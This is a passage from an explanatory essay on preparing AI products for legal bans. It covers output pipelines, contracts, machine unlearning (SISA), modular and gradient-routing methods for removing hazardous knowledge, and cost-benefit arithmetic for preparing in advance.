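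The third choice is to send everything the model produces through one program, which checks it, marks it as artificial and logs the result. This adds a small delay to each request, and a fault in the program can stop the whole product. But without it, a company has to find every route output takes out of the product. The trade site compliancehub.wiki (2026) lists the usual routes for an older feature: the main programming interface, batch jobs, automatic messages to other systems, stored copies, downloads and internal services. It estimates that in most organisations finding these routes takes longer than adding the marks.

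If a product has six such routes and each needs four functions (a filter, marking, logging and an age rule), engineers must build and test 24 separate connections. With a common path they need only ten, one for each route and one for each function. Adding a fifth function then takes one more connection, compared with six for separate routes. Separate routes can also have different safeguards. In January 2026, Grok's public account on X had stricter limits than its app and website.

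Resizing a picture or converting its format often strips out a signed label, so the label has to be added after those steps or be able to survive them. compliancehub.wiki warns companies against a private marking method that only their own software can detect. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice on marking must make their detectors work with one another by 2 February 2027, so a signatory that chose a private method for the December deadline would have to redo the work within two months.

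### Separate apps, stored versions and contracts

Putting a risky feature in its own app protects the main one, as it did for Baidu when China restricted AI companions. The drawback is that the separate app has a smaller audience from the start, as with ByteDance's companion app, Maoxiang. Separation also does not make the risky app lawful. *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* points out that most companion products had never had two-hour reminders or a way to respond to emotional dependence, so their makers had to build these from scratch whether or not the companions had their own app. Separate apps also don't spread the financial risk if they share one contested feature, as Dream Sports's did.

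A company can train one image model for general use and a second for adult customers, then withdraw the second without changing the first. However, it has to train, test and run two models.

Storing old versions of a model is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which cost about $40 a month at a typical cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte. Keeping an old version usable costs more, because the software around it changes and attackers learn its weaknesses. An ordinary rollback only undoes the latest update, so a company that thinks one ability may be banned should save a copy of the model just before training it to have that ability.

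Business customers may have built their own products on the feature, so contracts have to allow for its withdrawal. A provider that had promised 90 days' notice before removing any function could not have kept that promise and complied on time with New York's chatbot law, which took effect 65 days after it was signed. A workable contract therefore lets the provider withdraw or restrict a function immediately where a law requires it, but only in the places that law covers.

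The contract should also set the refund a customer gets if a function is removed. Suppose a customer pays $120,000 a year and loses one function after four months. The unused part of the fee is $80,000, but if the contract values that function at a quarter of the total, the refund is $20,000. If the contract doesn't set a value, the two sides will probably argue about it while the provider's engineers are trying to meet the deadline. If customers run copies of the provider's model, the contract should also require them to install new versions and delete old ones, as France's privacy regulator already suggests. Customers have good reason to resist these terms or ask for a lower price, because the terms move part of the legal risk to them.

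Consumer law limits the changes a contract can allow. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, a company may change a service beyond what is needed to keep it working properly only if the contract gives a valid reason, the change adds no cost for the customer, and the company tells the customer clearly. If the change does more than minor harm to the customer's use of the service, the customer can generally cancel without charge within 30 days.

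### Training in shards

Bans on data are harder to prepare for, because each training record can influence the whole of an ordinary model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to limit that influence, called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The company divides its training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and answers users by majority vote among the models. Because the models exchange nothing during training, deleting a record affects only the model trained on it.

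Dividing each shard's data into slices reduces the work further. The company adds one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before each addition. To delete a record, it goes back to the last copy saved before that record was added and retrains from there.

Suppose a company divides a million training photographs into ten shards of 100,000, each with five slices of 20,000. It trains a separate model on each shard, using the first slice, then the first two, and so on up to all five, and saves a copy after each stage. Each shard requires processing 20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000 + 80,000 + 100,000 = 300,000 photographs, or 3 million for all ten. If a customer then withdraws a photograph in the fourth slice of the seventh shard, the company loads the copy of that shard's model saved after the third stage and repeats the last two stages without the photograph. It processes about 180,000 photographs,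 or 6% of the original work. It also has to delete the two later copies, which were trained on the photograph.

The time saved by sharding shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If requests fall on shards at random, *K* requests affect an average share of 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K* of the *S* shards. With ten shards, one request affects 10% of them, ten requests affect about 65% and thirty affect about 96%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saved time only with fewer than three requests per shard.

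They tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting shoppers by their purchases | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Reading house numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| Recognising 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19 points |

The accuracy loss on ImageNet was large because each model saw only a twentieth of the examples of every object. Starting from a model pretrained on other images reduced the loss, to about 4 points on a task with 100 kinds of object and ten shards. But a company that starts from a pretrained model cannot use sharding to delete anything from that model's original training data.

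Unlike individual deletion requests, a ban covers a whole category of data at once. If photographs of children are spread evenly, banning them affects every shard, and SISA saves no retraining. If the company has instead put them all in the last slice of one shard, it can discard that slice and use the copy of the model it saved before adding it, with no retraining. This requires data lineage good enough to identify the photographs before training. Grouping them also has a drawback even without a ban, since only one of the ten models has learned from pictures of children and the other nine can outvote it. Bourtoule and colleagues warned of a similar risk, that grouping people who are likely to ask for deletion might make predictions less fair.

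SISA suits a modest classifier with few deletions, such as a bank's fraud model. For a large language model, 20 full-sized models would have to answer every request. The 1,000 saved copies, at two terabytes each, would take up two petabytes and cost about $40,000 a month to store. Researchers were still testing variants on image classifiers in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026). For language models, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions SISA only as an inspiration for future work.

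### Leaving out a module

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Many of its layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small program called a router chooses a few of them to run for each piece of text. In an ordinary model of this kind, all the experts train together on all the data, so no expert corresponds to a particular data source.

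Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained a public model with 7 billion weights on public web text and then froze it. For each restricted dataset, they copied the public model's expert blocks and trained only the copy on that data, alongside the frozen original. Because each copy learned to work with the same public model, they could combine the copies afterwards without anyone pooling the data. To stop using a dataset, the operator deletes the copy trained on it and the matching row in the router, which requires no further training.

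The full version had 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion were active at a time. It used seven restricted datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

A smaller version of the model with four experts scored an average of 47.8 on 24 tasks, against 51.5 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data with twice as much computing. With the same computing budget, and so only half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3. The public model alone scored 36.9. The separable design therefore gave up about 4 points, a fairly small loss for being able to drop a dataset in minutes. However, a later version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computing per request as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights.

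A model can keep an ability after the data that supported it is left out. The researchers filtered news out of the public model's training text, but the model still scored 76.0 for writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. Deleting the news expert would be an easy way to meet a rule against using a publisher's articles, but it would not be enough to meet a rule against generating news articles. The guarantee also covers only data used solely to train the expert, so a copy of an article in the public text would stay in the model.

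*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) shows that experts can also be removed from a model assembled from already trained models. In one version of the method, the parts that all experts share are still an average that includes the removed expert. The paper recommends that version only where perfect unlearning is unnecessary.

### Confining an ability to chosen weights

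Researchers have tried to control where in a model an ability develops, which could make the ability easier to remove if a rule bans it. Training adjusts the model's weights using the *gradient*, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block part of the gradient whenever a training example concerns a chosen subject, so that the model learns that subject mainly in weights set aside for it. They then delete those weights.

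In one test, researchers added spare neurons to a model with 28 million weights and trained it on children's stories. They directed what it learned from stories about forests and trees towards the spare neurons, deleted those neurons, and briefly trained the rest to repair the damage. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, this method worked better than filtering out the labelled ones and retraining.

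The proposed explanation is *absorption*. Once some weights have begun to specialise in a subject, the model tends to use them for related examples too, even unlabelled ones. In another experiment, researchers routed only the word "California" to one place in the model, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same place. This matters because nobody can label every dangerous page among billions. But a company could also lose abilities it wants to keep, since what the model learned from lawful material near the banned subject may end up in the weights the company deletes.

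The successor, Selective Gradient Masking, treats training examples in three ways. Examples clearly about the risky subject may change only the reserved weights. The model processes clearly harmless examples with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. Uncertain examples train the whole model as usual. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove.

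Relearning biology then took 92 million tokens (pieces of words) of further training, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. After RMU, an earlier unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals, it took only 13 million. In a separate test, the researchers left a fifth of the material they wanted to remove unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. The model learned about as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, less than 1% as many. This leakage fell as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

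Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, went further and gave each risky subject its own module. Their method, GRAM, lets an operator turn the virology module on for an approved laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. One training run produced five versions of the model, where filtering the data would have taken five runs. If the method worked for a very large run, estimated earlier at $480 million, five versions would cost $480 million instead of $2.4 billion.

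| Method | Largest model tested | Main subject removed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing (2024) | 0.7 billion weights | Forest stories, in a smaller model | Repair training after deletion |
| Selective Gradient Masking (2025) | 0.25 billion | Biology | 5–6% more computing for the same general quality |
| GRAM (2026) | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language | Small loss on general text, and extra modules to store |
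| REX (2026) | 35 billion | Knowledge useful for biological weapons or cyberattacks | Up to about 6 points of general knowledge |

The first three methods have to be in place before training begins. Even a model with 5 billion weights is small by current standards. Roland and colleagues concede that using GRAM in production would take significant effort, and that nobody knows how the later stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, would affect the separation. They add that clean separation may be impossible when the banned ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, as it would under a ban on automating AI research. Shilov and colleagues expect that users could get around their method, as they can with data filtering, by supplying the missing knowledge in a request.

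REX, the fourth method, suits companies that did not prepare. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) add eight new experts to each layer of a finished mixture-of-experts model and train them on the hazardous subject, while training the original experts on general text. They then remove the new experts and apply RMU lightly to the remaining model. On the Qwen3.5 model, accuracy on questions about biological weapons fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly in biology and health.

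On another model, Intern-S2, removing the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then brought it down to 29.6%. The researchers also report that after 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, Qwen3.5 rose only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone. Intern-S2 recovered more, to 55.0%. For both models, they kept the new experts in place during this training to absorb anything hazardous, then removed them again. The results are therefore encouraging for a developer that updates its own model, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if someone else downloaded the public version, which no longer has those experts, and trained it further.

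### When preparing pays

A company can decide whether to prepare by comparing the cost now with the expected saving later. It should prepare if

*p* × (*L* − *R*) > *C*

- *p* is the probability that a ban on the feature arrives during the product's life.
- *L* is the cost of complying late, without preparation.
- *R* is the cost of complying with preparation.
- *C* is the cost of preparing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a late retrofit would cost $15 million, a prepared one $3 million, and the preparation $2 million. Preparing saves $12 million on the retrofit if the ban comes, so it pays on average if the probability of a ban is more than 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. If the company thinks the chance is 30%, preparing is worth $1.6 million on average. At 10%, it loses $0.8 million on average.

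The result is sensitive to things that a first estimate tends to leave out:

| Change to the illustration | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The company expects the ban in three years and discounts money at 10% a year | 22% |
| The preparation has only an even chance of fitting the final rule | 33% |
| Upkeep costs another $0.5 million a year for four years | 33% |
| A late retrofit also loses $10 million in revenue while the feature is off | 9% |

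One preparation may also serve several rules. If three possible rules each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 27%. A common output path that would help with all three is then worth building at these prices, although no single rule would justify it. Fine-tuning a model to one state's list of forbidden behaviours doesn't serve several rules in this way.

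The same arithmetic applies to training. If Selective Gradient Masking added 6% to the cost of a training run and spared the company a second run, it would save money on average once the chance of a ban passed about 6%. That threshold is low, but it assumes that the method works on a model thousands of times larger than the one Shilov and colleagues tested. If the company thought the method had a 50% chance of working at that scale, the threshold would rise to about 12%.

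Companies have little data for estimating what later compliance will cost. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or up to 17% of a system's total expense. Both figures cover duties already in the law, so they give only a rough idea of the cost of complying with a future ban. Marino and Lane expect manual checks to become too slow for systems that change constantly, and propose software that would find breaches and repair them. This software would need an up-to-date description of the whole system, which is expensive to assemble if nobody kept one from the start.

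### Whether late changes really cost more

The rule depends on the gap between *L* and *R*, and software engineers disagree about how large such gaps usually are. The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the classic view in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He wrote that on large projects, correcting a mistake after delivery could cost about 100 times as much as correcting it while the team was still writing the requirements. In 2001 Boehm and Victor Basili put the ratio closer to five for small, non-critical systems. They added that good design could lower the ratio for large systems by confining most corrections to small, self-contained parts.

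In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested the belief that delayed problems are harder to fix, using 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They found that correcting problems in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than correcting them soon after they arose. They concluded that new working methods meant to catch problems earlier are not guaranteed to help.

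In the illustration, if complying costs $3 million with preparation and 100 times as much without it, spending $2 million to prepare would pay off even at a ban probability below 1%. If complying late cost only one and a half times as much, preparation would save $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million spent, even if the ban were certain.

Both sides studied mistakes, whereas a banned feature usually works as its makers intended. Still, the two findings fit different layers of an AI product fairly well. Dream11 turned off its paid contests in a morning without having prepared, and planning would have saved its engineers almost no work. Undoing what a base model has learned can take a new training run. Preparing the upper layers for a ban is therefore worthwhile only if it takes very little work, while preparing the weights can justify much more.

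Programmers have a maxim against building for imagined needs, "you aren't gonna need it". The need may never arise, and the extra code takes time to write and makes other changes harder. Legislation gives the maxim some support. A company that had started retraining its model to obey the rule against "I" and "me" in New York's draft chatbot bill would have wasted the work. Companies also learn more by waiting. The EU's ban on nudification, for example, was likely almost nine months before companies had to comply.

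A company that builds a switch for each country also makes it easier for governments to demand its use. If a feature protects people from the state, it can therefore be an advantage that the feature is hard to withdraw. Apple could not turn off its strongest backup encryption for existing British users, so the government's order did not remove their protection at once.

The usual reply to the maxim is that some preparation costs almost nothing or is useful anyway. OpenAI's stored version of GPT-4o, for example, proved useful without any ban. Waiting works less well for training, because a company cannot add separable modules to a finished run, and the closest retrofit, REX, lost some of the model's general knowledge.

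### Plans that regulators approve in advance

In regulated industries, a company may also need permission to change its product, and the wait can cost more than the engineering. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers obtain some of that permission in advance. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its first application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. The agency's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

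According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the changes and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in lung scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test images and commit the maker to releasing the new version only if it found at least as many tumours as the old one.

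The FDA's scheme covers improvements that the manufacturer can foresee, and it does not protect anyone from a ban. But a manufacturer might use the same format to plan a withdrawal, describing how it would switch off one function and test that the rest of the device still worked safely. The FDA's decision on whether to authorise such a plan would depend on the device, because removing some functions, such as a warning, could harm patients.

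The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. If the provider specified a change at the first formal assessment and recorded it in the technical documents, the change does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment. It is less clear whether specifying a change in advance also protects an older system's exemption under Article 111, which depends on a different test.
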